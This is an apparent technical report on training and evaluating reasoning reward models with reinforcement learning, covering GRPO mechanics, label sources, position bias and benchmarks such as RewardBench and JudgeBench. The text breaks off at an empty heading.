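# Training reward models with large-scale reinforcement learning so that they generalise

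## Reward models and what it means for one to generalise

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI system so that developers can train that system on the results. Reward models entered language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that score well. People cannot rate every response the policy produces during training, so the reward model rates them instead, and the policy learns from its mistakes as well as its correct ratings.

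Since 2025, many groups have used reinforcement learning to train reward models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They report that these models judge unfamiliar material better than older reward models do. Whether this is true depends on what "unfamiliar" means and on what the older models lacked.

### Scores for a pair of responses

The basic data in reward modelling is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, gives a pair about Schrödinger's cat. One response says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with the cat metaphorically both alive and dead until someone observes it. The other is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The superposition answer is correct, so it is labelled as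 better.

A scalar reward model turns each response into one number. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model, which maps the model's internal state at the end of the response to a score. To connect scores with preferences they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that A beats B is

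$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. A single score therefore can't be interpreted by itself.

Liu and colleagues ran an openly available scalar model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, on the cat pair. The correct response scored 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Treating these as Bradley-Terry scores gives the correct response a σ(0.01), or about 0.502, probability of winning, barely better than chance. A third response, which repeats the entanglement error and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. The correct response's probability of beating it is σ(4.48 − 4.66) = σ(−0.18), or about 0.455,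 so the model ranks the wrong answer higher.

Training uses the same difference in scores. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where "chosen" is the response labelled as better. The loss is about 0.79 at a difference of −0.18, about 0.69 at 0.01 and about 0.13 at 2. Minimising it over many thousands of pairs pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The standard measure of success is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gets the first cat pair right, by 0.01, and the second wrong.

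Suppose that a policy in training produces both the correct answer and the longer wrong one. The wrong one earns more reward, so the update makes answers like it more probable. Similar failures occur beyond the cat example. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest scalar models of 2024, did worse than chance when the wrong response had the more favourable style, picking the right one only 46.6% of the time.

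### Judges that write a verdict

The alternative is a generative reward model, or judge, which keeps the language model's ordinary text output and writes its assessment. Any capable language model can judge from a prompt alone. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge, briefly explain its comparison, ignore the length and order of the responses, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge.

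*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares answer-only judges, which output just a verdict, with "thinking" judges, which generate a reasoning trace and then a verdict conditioned on both the responses and the trace. Given the cat pair, an answer-only judge outputs a single letter, while a thinking judge can first write down what Schrödinger's cat illustrates and then check each response against that.

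*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of reasoning judges that are prompted to classify each task as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. For a chat task, which includes factual conversation, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. On a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It chose the response with the shorter list of symptoms, citing its accuracy.

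Scalar models use less compute than judges because they don't generate text. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) says they often do well on material like their training data but don't explain why one response is better than another. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describes their generalisation as "usually lower" than that of judges, and warns that both types still struggle on material unlike their training data.

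### Five ways in which test material can differ

Material is in distribution if it comes from the same sources as the training data, and out of distribution if it differs from that data in some stated way. The difference needs to be stated because a judge can cope with one kind and fail on another. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's input as two draws, one from a distribution of questions and one from a distribution of responses. Either distribution can change while the other stays fixed.

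Judges can do worse on new prompts even when the subject and difficulty stay the same. Singh and colleagues trained judges on Olympiad-style mathematics problems, then tested them on fresh responses to those problems and to others held back from the same collection. Nearly all the judges did worse on the held-back problems. When the domain changed too, reinforcement learning brought no visible gain in the tests that *RM-OPD* (2026) reports, which used everyday chat to test judges whose training centred on three other domains. A judge trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains scored 58.14%, the base model 59.43%, and a judge that combined several domain specialists 60.98%. These gaps are small. The chat portion of RM-Bench has 129 prompts with three same-style comparisons each, so the mixed-domain judge trails the base model by about five comparisons in 387.

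**Responses from newer or older models.** Another test keeps the questions the same but changes which models answer them. Singh and colleagues sorted language models into a weak, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems per attempt, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%. Every judge trained on responses from the weak group lost accuracy on responses from the strong group. Judges trained on the strong group also did worse on the weak group's responses in all cases but one, so the losses cannot be explained by strong models' mistakes being harder to spot alone. Retraining on the newer responses recovered up to 7.6 percentage points. Singh and colleagues trained the judges with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target text, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of good and bad outputs.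 They did not use reinforcement learning.

**A new judging format.** A judge trained to choose between two responses may have to pick the best of several, or rate a single response from 1 to 5. This changes little for a scalar model, which scores each response separately anyway, but it can change which of two judges performs better. On creative writing, *RM-OPD*'s combined judge beat the mixed-domain one by 5.30 points when picking the best of several responses (52.32% against 47.02%), but lost to it by 2.76 points when comparing two (64.96% against 67.72%). A ranking of training methods based on one format may therefore not hold in the other.

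**Different preferences or criteria.** Which of two responses is better can depend on the standard used to compare them. A reader who wants a one-line answer about Schrödinger's cat and a reader who wants a full explanation will rank a short and a long correct answer in opposite orders. A scalar model's standard is built into its weights, whereas a judge can be given a new one in its prompt, though it may not apply it well. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested two families of language models at successive stages of training by having them compare stories. When asked which story was more creative, both base models passed a basic competence check that every later version failed. The training was not aimed at judging, so the result illustrates how a judge can misapply a criterion but doesn't measure the problem in reward models.

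**Policy-induced shift.** The last difference arises while the reward model is in use. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a policy moves further from familiar text as it trains, so the reward model must extrapolate rather than interpolate. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, for example, the judges learned from pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit, but during policy training they compared pairs of new stories sampled from the current policy, which changed with every update. Accuracy on the Reddit pairs is therefore a different measurement from accuracy on the policy's stories.

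This differs from the arrival of a newer model because the reward model itself causes the change. The policy's responses drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, errors included. If padding raises the score of a wrong answer about the cat, later responses will contain more padding, and the reward model will score more of the cases it gets wrong. Researchers call the resulting decline in real quality overoptimisation.

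### The claim, and what usually comes with it

This report examines the claim that training a judge by reinforcement learning makes it more accurate on out-of-distribution material than other training does. Chen and colleagues make a typical version of this claim. They first train their judge by distillation, which is SFT on text written by a stronger model. They argue that distilled judges often overfit to patterns in the training data, so they add a stage of reinforcement learning to restore the ability to generalise. In that stage, the judge writes its own reasoning and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. They update the judge using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several sampled outputs for the same prompt.

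"Generalises better" can mean that a reward model is more accurate on unfamiliar material, or that it loses less accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar material. A training method that adds five points of accuracy everywhere raises accuracy on unfamiliar material but leaves the drop unchanged. Accuracy on unfamiliar material is what matters to someone choosing a reward model, but only a smaller drop shows that the method helps with unfamiliarity in particular.

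The larger difficulty is separating the effects of three changes that usually come together: the reward model outputs text instead of a number, it writes reasoning before its verdict, and its developers train it by reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, against 78.8% for the best scalar model. The scalar model led on two of the three, by 95.1% to 90.9% and by 70.5% to 69.8%, but RM-R1 had the higher average because it led by 83.9% to 70.9% on the third, RM-Bench. The two models differ in all three respects, and also in their underlying language model and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the 2.7-point gap.

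Parts of the bundle can produce gains without reinforcement learning. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues collects comparisons between a scalar model and a judge built on the same base model. In one of them, from Zhang and colleagues' *Generative Verifiers*, each reward model picked the best of 32 answers to questions outside its training distribution. The judge picked a correct answer 44.6% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, against about 39% for the scalar model, and 56.1% against 53.0% on a broad test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues train their judge by next-token prediction, which is ordinary supervised learning.

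Written reasoning had a similar effect in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. They trained one model on about 9,000 examples to give only the verdict, and it averaged 76.6%. Distillation on the same examples with reasoning included gave 79.2%. The full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning, reached 81.2%, but that stage also added the rest of the training data, so the final two-point gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

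Raychev and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own study. They trained their thinking judges with GRPO and their answer-only judges with SFT, so they describe the result as a comparison of two practical pipelines, not a measurement of what reasoning contributes. To attribute a result to reinforcement learning itself, researchers have to use the same base model and data, allow written reasoning in every condition, and vary only the training method.

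## How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Reinforcement learning needs only the label of each preference pair to train a judge, whereas supervised fine-tuning also needs target text for the judge to reproduce. The recipes below all use GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning.

### From a labelled pair to an update

A judge might compare the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one correct ("superposition") and one wrong ("entanglement"). A program first inserts the question and both responses into a prompt template. The template in *J1*, a recipe from Meta for training judges (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), asks the judge for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison, a reference answer where helpful, and finally a verdict of A or B.

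The judge then writes several complete outputs for this prompt. It samples each token randomly, so the outputs differ. In one, it may write that the cat illustrates superposition and choose the superposition answer. In another, it may rate the two responses equally accurate and choose the entanglement answer for its style.

Next, the program extracts the final letter from each output and compares it with the label. In J1, a match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch earns 0. The program does not score the reasoning, so an output that picks the right response because of its formatting earns as much as one that gets the physics right. Researchers call this an outcome-only reward.

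Finally, GRPO compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the judge's weights. The updated judge then generates new outputs for other pairs, and the cycle repeats.

### The objective

In this stage the judge takes the place that the policy has in ordinary RLHF. Let x be the judging prompt, j a complete output (reasoning and verdict), and π_θ(j | x) the probability that a judge with weights θ writes j. Chen and colleagues give the goal for RM-R1 as

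$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,j)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

R is the reward, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the judge from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the judge's output probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the judge's outputs can drift far from ordinary text if that increases the reward.

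To turn this goal into updates, GRPO samples a group of G outputs for each prompt and gives each output an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

An earlier method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead and so saves the cost of that network. For the t-th token of output i, it then computes the term

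$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The update maximises the average of this term, first over the tokens of each output, then over the group and over all prompts. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. It starts at 1, and the update raises it when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip limits how much one batch of samples can change the judge. Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the objective stops rewarding an increase once a token is 20% more probable than before, or a decrease once it is 20% less probable.

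Every token in an output has the same advantage. Training therefore makes a sound comparison less probable if it ends in the wrong verdict, and makes a false statement more probable if a correct verdict follows it. These errors average out over many samples only if sound reasoning leads to correct verdicts more often than unsound reasoning does. Because of the division by length, a wrong verdict after 1,000 tokens penalises each token half as much as a wrong verdict after 500.

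### Eight samples, six correct

Suppose that the judge writes eight outputs for the cat pair, the group size that Raychev and colleagues use, and that six reach the correct verdict. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.58, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73.$$

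The six positive advantages and the two negative ones sum to zero, so each wrong output counts three times as much as each correct one. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gets +0.54 and −1.62, in the same proportion.) In general, if a share p of the group is correct, the advantages are √((1−p)/p) for correct outputs and −√(p/(1−p)) for wrong ones.

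The advantages do not depend on the particular values chosen for the two rewards. With +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor multiplying them.

This casts doubt on one of J1's ablations. Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts and concluded that it made the 8-billion-parameter judge marginally worse. The judge's score fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a test of instruction-following, but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. If their software divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and every output gets one of two rewards, the change should have had almost no effect. The differences amount to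 about 13 of 205 pairs and 10 of 350. Random variation between training runs could explain them, as could a third reward value for outputs without a readable verdict. Gaps of a few points on test sets this small are weak evidence about a training recipe.

### Groups in which every verdict agrees

Now suppose that all eight outputs reach the correct verdict. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. With no signal from the rewards, only the KL penalty affects the update, and it pulls the judge back towards the frozen copy. The same happens when all eight verdicts are wrong, even though the judge most needs to improve on those pairs.

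Easy pairs therefore waste computation. If the judge gets a pair right 95% of the time, all eight outputs will be correct with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about two groups in three contribute nothing. At 75% accuracy, only about one group in ten is wasted. The waste grows during training because more pairs become easy as the judge improves. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare mistake, but each extra output takes more computation.

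The alternative is to choose pairs near the limit of the judge's ability. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) selected the data for its warm-up stage, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, in this way. The judge attempted each of 10,000 pairs three times, and the researchers kept the 1,496 it got wrong at least once. Further filters for diversity and accuracy reduced the set to 707.

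The same test would suit GRPO, with two reservations. It keeps pairs that the judge always gets wrong, which give no training signal. It also concentrates labelling errors, because a competent judge is marked wrong on any mislabelled pair. In GRPO, these errors can strongly reinforce bad judgements. If the label is wrong and seven of eight outputs pick the truly better response, the one mistaken output gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

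Huang and colleagues also use a graded reward in their reinforcement learning. Their judge scores how much better the chosen response is from 1 to 3, and part of the reward depends on how close this score is to a reference value. Outputs with the same correct verdict can then receive different rewards, so a unanimous group still provides some training signal. They kept the scale short because the judge drifted towards extreme scores during training.

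### Where the labels come from

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, but most requests to a chatbot have no key. In judge training, the judge instead has to pick the better of two responses, and a program checks its choice against a label that records which one is better. The hard part is then obtaining pairs with reliable labels.

Whitehouse and colleagues built theirs without human annotators, using a dataset from earlier work at Meta. About 17,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, a language model writes a "noisy" variant of the instruction and answers it. That answer becomes the worse response to the original instruction. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat for a ten-year-old, and the variant asks for one for physics students. An explanation for physics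 students can be fluent and correct, but it doesn't do what the user asked. Another 5,000 prompts come from MATH, a set of competition problems, where the worse response is one that fails to reach the known answer.

Building pairs this way is cheap and covers open-ended requests, but the labels can be wrong. If the variant barely differs from the original, the supposedly worse response may be just as good. The pairs also emphasise departures from the instruction and wrong answers, whereas people often choose between two responses that are both correct and on topic. J1's results fit this limitation. Training raised the 70B judge's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on pairs with checkable answers, but by only 0.4 points on pairs that people had labelled by preference.

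Other groups combine several sources of labels. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced a family of judges called RRM, assembled about 420,000 pairs, including 80,000 from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and 80,000 that GPT-4o labelled. For another 180,000, small models answered questions with known solutions, and a rule-based program picked one correct and one incorrect answer. However, five of every eight pairs in the 32B judge's training mixture came from Skywork, and the 7B judge's mixture had no pairs checked against known solutions. A judge trained on GPT-4o's labels is rewarded for agreeing with GPT-4o even when GPT-4o is wrong.

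Chen and colleagues also used Skywork, but found that in one of its component sources, every rejected response contained a chat-formatting marker that the accepted responses lacked. Rejected responses there also tended to run over several conversational turns, while accepted ones had a single turn. A judge could have earned full reward on these pairs by looking for the marker, regardless of its reasoning about mathematics or code. Chen and colleagues removed the entire source, which made up about 30% of the dataset. They added 10,000 mathematics pairs and 8,000 coding pairs, many of which paired working code with a copy containing a deliberate bug.

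### Three recipes

The table compares the main settings for J1, RRM and RM-R1.

| | J1 | RRM | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama Instruct, 8B and 70B | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B to 32B | Qwen Instruct, or Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B to 32B |
| Distillation on judging examples | None | None | About 8,700 examples for the Instruct versions, none for the others |
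| Pairs for reinforcement learning | 22,000 | About 420,000 in the full pool | About 64,000 for the Instruct versions |
| Main prompt | Write criteria, compare, add a reference answer where helpful | Apply a fixed list of criteria, starting with whether the response follows the instruction | Write a rubric for chat, or solve the problem first for reasoning tasks |
| Reward for a right or wrong verdict | 1 or 0 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
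| Outputs per prompt | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.01 (8B), 0 (70B) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

For the reason given above, the difference in reward values has no real effect on training. The starting model matters more, because GRPO can only raise the probability of something the judge already sometimes writes. If the judge never solves a problem itself before comparing two answers to it, GRPO has no such output to give a positive advantage.

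The recipes get this initial behaviour from different sources. RRM's starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. *Reward Reasoning Model* says RRM learns to judge without any reasoning traces as training data, but this is true only of traces of judging. Whitehouse and colleagues start with ordinary instruction-tuned models and rely on the prompt to bring out reasoning. During training, the outputs of most of their pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens and included criteria, reference answers and rechecks of whether a response was correct.

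Chen and colleagues instead show the judge worked examples. They first asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason through each pair. About a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. For these, they gave OpenAI's o3 the failed reasoning and the correct label and had it write a corrected version. They trained the judge to reproduce the full set of examples before reinforcement learning began. Because o3 was given the answer, the correct verdicts in its versions are weak evidence that the reasoning is good.

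Without this warm start from distillation, the outputs of a 14B judge grew steadily longer, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of the run. With it, the outputs first became shorter and then longer, while the reward rose smoothly. Distillation may not explain the whole difference, because the run without it also added a point to the reward for correct formatting. RM-R1 decided the question about sickle-cell symptoms on accuracy, but the judge without distillation preferred the longer list and praised its coverage.

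The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a second template, in which the judge writes an evaluation plan and then carries it out. Six benchmark scores changed by at most 2.3 points, some up and some down. In RM-R1, adding instructions to write rubrics and classify the task raised the score on RewardBench, a widely used test set, by a total of 1.3 points.

### Scoring one response from pairwise labels

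A judge that compares two responses is awkward to use when a policy produces many answers to one prompt, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. A judge that scores one response at a time avoids this problem, but it is difficult to train on preference pairs because they don't include a score for each response.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge with the same 22,000 pairs. They split each pair into two prompts, each with the question and one response, so the judge reasons about each response without seeing the other. It gives each response a score from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1. The program then compares the two scores and gives a reward of 1 if they put the responses in the same order as the label. For example, the judge gets the reward if it gives the superposition answer 8.2 and the entanglement answer 6.5, but not if those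 scores are swapped.

As with a Bradley-Terry model, the label constrains only how the two scores compare, so a score of 8.2 has no fixed meaning. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's, but J1's reward is the same whether the chosen response leads by 0.1 or by 5. The scores from J1's single-response judge lie closer together than those from a J1 variant that sees both responses and scores each one.

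A coarse scale produces ties when two responses deserve similar scores. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, the 8B single-response judge gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the untrained model. Averaging the scores from several of the judge's outputs reduces ties further but requires generating more text.

### Position bias

When a judge sees both responses, their order can influence its verdict, which researchers call position bias. *J4R* (2025), another method for training judges, describes the usual way to measure this, which is to present each pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same response. Consistency falls as tasks get harder and is very poor on reasoning tasks, perhaps because order decides the verdict when the judge cannot tell which response is better.

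Reinforcement learning on verdicts does not stop the order of the responses from affecting a judge's decisions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured this effect in finished judges. On a set of instruction-following pairs, RRM-7B scored 75.8% or 29.6% depending on the order. The average is 52.7%, hardly better than chance. On another set, a 7B version of RM-R1 fell from 81.8% to 69.9% when the order changed. RRM's prompt includes an instruction not to let order affect the decision, so an instruction alone is evidently not enough.

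The accuracy reward explains part of this. If the judge cannot tell two responses apart, and the better one is equally likely to come first or second, always choosing the first earns an average reward of 0.5. Random guessing earns the same, so the reward does not discourage the habit.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried two remedies on their 8B judge. The first was to put both orders of every pair into the same training batch. The second was a consistency reward, which pays 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. On PPE Correctness they obtained these results:

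| Training | Accuracy in each order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 54.7% / 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% / 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders in each batch | 59.2% / 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Consistency reward | 58.4% / 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Training on both orders barely changed consistency here. The consistency reward cut the share of reversed verdicts by about eight percentage points but did not make the judge more accurate in either order. Whitehouse and colleagues' main benchmark scores for J1 come from the version with both orders in each batch, so the consistency reward does not contribute to them.

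The single-response judge cannot have this bias because it scores each response separately. It ranked 53.8% of the same pairs correctly, with ties counted as errors. That is more than the 43.9% that the best 8B pairwise judge ranks correctly in both orders, but less than the roughly 58% that it ranks correctly in a single order.

### When a consistency bonus cancels

Raychev and colleagues designed a different consistency reward. Each correct output earns 1, plus another 1 if the majority vote over the eight outputs is correct for both orders of the pair.

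If the majority is also correct in the other order, the bonus changes the rewards in the group with six correct verdicts from six 1s and two 0s to six 2s and two 0s. The mean rises from 0.75 to 1.5 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.866. The advantages are (2 − 1.5)/0.866 ≈ +0.58 and (0 − 1.5)/0.866 ≈ −1.73, the same as without the bonus.

The bonus multiplies every correct reward in the group by the same factor, and GRPO divides that factor out again. If a_i is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is r_i = c·a_i, with c equal to 1 or 2 for the whole group, and

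$$\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r + \delta} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{s_a + \delta/c}.$$

The bars denote group means, s_r and s_a are the standard deviations of the rewards and of the a_i, and δ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The value of c affects only δ. The bonus raises the recorded rewards, so it would seem to work on a chart of training progress, but it has almost no influence on the judge. Raychev and colleagues report this about their own code, so they do not credit the bonus with any of their judges' gains.

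J1's rule withholds the reward from correct verdicts instead of adding to it. Its effect depends on how the program matches outputs across the two orders, which Whitehouse and colleagues do not specify. A judge that leans towards whichever response comes first might give six correct verdicts out of eight when the better response is first, but only two when it is second. With an ordinary accuracy reward, the advantages of correct and wrong outputs would differ by 2.31 in both orders.

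Suppose that the program pairs each output from one order with one from the other and rewards both only if both are correct. In the most likely pairing, both correct outputs from the second order are paired with correct outputs from the first, so two outputs in each order earn the reward. The values in the second order stay the same. In the first, two correct outputs get +1.73, while the other four get −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. The average gap between correct and wrong outputs in that order shrinks from 2.31 to 0.77. The judge now learns less from the order in which its bias happens to help and as much as before from the other, so the net effect works against the bias. But the signal is noisy because four correct verdicts count as failures.

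If the program instead makes one decision for the whole pair, for instance by majority vote, then c is 1 when the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. Only pairs with c = 1 produce the usual advantages; the rest produce none, so the rule would discard the pairs on which order matters most, including the biased example. The fall in reversed verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% fits one-to-one matching better, but a single training run is not enough to be sure.

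*J4R* trains the judge to ignore the order of a pair of responses by changing the algorithm instead of the reward. Its version of GRPO treats the two orders as equivalent starting points, and the paper reports gains in both consistency and accuracy.

Larger models still need this precaution. J1's 70B judge reversed about one verdict in five when the responses changed places. When Raychev and colleagues use a judge to train a policy, they therefore run it on both orders of every pair and discard the pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgements and leaves in the pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders.

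## How generalisation is measured

Researchers test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts and responses with labels marking the better responses. A benchmark score depends on how researchers count correct judgements, how the benchmark's builders chose the responses, and how similar the benchmark is to the training data.

### Accuracy and guessing

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model gets right. Random guessing scores 50%. When a judge reads both responses in one prompt, researchers often show it each pair in only one order.

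Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both presentation orders. A judge that guesses independently in each order is right half the time in a single order, so its position-consistent accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

A judge that always picks the first response also scores 50% on single orders, but its position-consistent score is 0% because it picks a different response when the order is swapped. A judge that picks the response with more commas scores 50% on both measures if commas are unrelated to quality, because it picks the same response in either order.

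A real judge's verdicts in the two response orders can be nearly independent. When Whitehouse and colleagues tested the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on PPE Correctness, it was right in both orders 30.2% of the time. Given its single-order scores, independent verdicts would both be right 29.6% of the time, so the model was barely more likely to be right in one order when it was right in the other. For J1's 70B judge, independence would give 52.7%, but it scored 61.2%.

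Scores on the two measures are not comparable, although papers often print them side by side. J1's 70B judge scores 82.7% on RM-Bench and 60.0% on JudgeBench, but the RM-Bench score uses only one response order, while the JudgeBench score requires the judge to be correct in both. When each order is scored separately, the judge gets 68.9% and 72.6% on JudgeBench, so the stricter measure accounts for about half of the 22.7-point gap.

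Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks the right response above all the others. With one right response among N, guessing scores 1/N, or 25% when N is four. These chance levels assume that the reward model never gives two responses the same score. If ties count as errors, a model can score below chance.

### How the benchmarks were built

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of answers drawn from existing datasets, with labels verified by people. Some chat pairs compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Coding pairs compare working code with buggy code, and many safety pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer. Some pairs offer shortcuts. In the mathematics pairs, for example, the right answer is a person's reference solution and the wrong one is a language model's attempt, so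 a judge could succeed by recognising machine-written text.

JudgeBench removes that shortcut. In the version Whitehouse and colleagues use, GPT-4o wrote both responses in each of the 350 pairs, one correct and one incorrect. RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, also keeps the two responses close in content, but varies their style to test whether more attractive presentation misleads the reward model.

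*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most prompts one right and three wrong responses. How responses are labelled depends on the domain. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". For factual accuracy, two language models must agree on the label. For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote over sampled answers and then checked every example by hand. The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and does not strongly prefer one right answer to another.

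*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark which has two parts. PPE Preference uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. PPE Correctness uses responses to five public tests whose answers a program can check. RMB, another 2024 benchmark, covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. RMB's labels reflect the preferences of people or language models rather than a check of correctness.

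The table includes RMGAP, a 2026 benchmark described below. The RewardBench and RMB scores are from the best scalar model that Chen and colleagues compared with RM-R1. The RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE scores are the highest that Whitehouse and colleagues report. These scores and the RewardBench 2 score date from 2025, so newer models may have scored higher.

| Benchmark | Responses | Source of labels | Shift it can test | High score |
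|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs from existing datasets | Existing labels, checked by people | New prompts, including trick instructions | 95.1% pairwise |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Programs, votes, language models and people | New user prompts, best-of-four format | 84.1% overall |
| RM-Bench | Pairs with subtle errors, in several styles | The way the pairs were built | Misleading style | 88.6% pairwise |
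| JudgeBench | 350 pairs by GPT-4o | Known answers | Hard problems, one strong model's responses | 68.9% position-consistent |
| PPE Preference | 10,200 pairs by 20 models | Chatbot Arena users | Real users' preferences, over 121 languages | 68.3% pairwise |
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 pairs by four models | Known answers and programs | New subjects and tasks | 76.5% pairwise |
| RMB | Pairs and larger sets | Preferences of people or language models | New tasks, best-of-N format | 70.5% overall |
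| RMGAP | 1,097 sets of four styles | The way the prompts were built | Different preferences | 69.97% pairwise, 49.27% best-of-four |

A score well below 100% can still leave little room for improvement. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on several older preference datasets to 60–70%. If PPE Preference has a similar limit, 68.3% may be close to the best possible score. That could partly explain why J1 gained only 0.4 points there, along with the training labels discussed earlier.

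Whether a benchmark tests a shift also depends on the reward model's training data. RewardBench is a shift for a judge trained only on mathematics, but much less of one for a judge trained on chat, safety and code. All eight sets of responses are fixed, so none of them tests policy-induced shift.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

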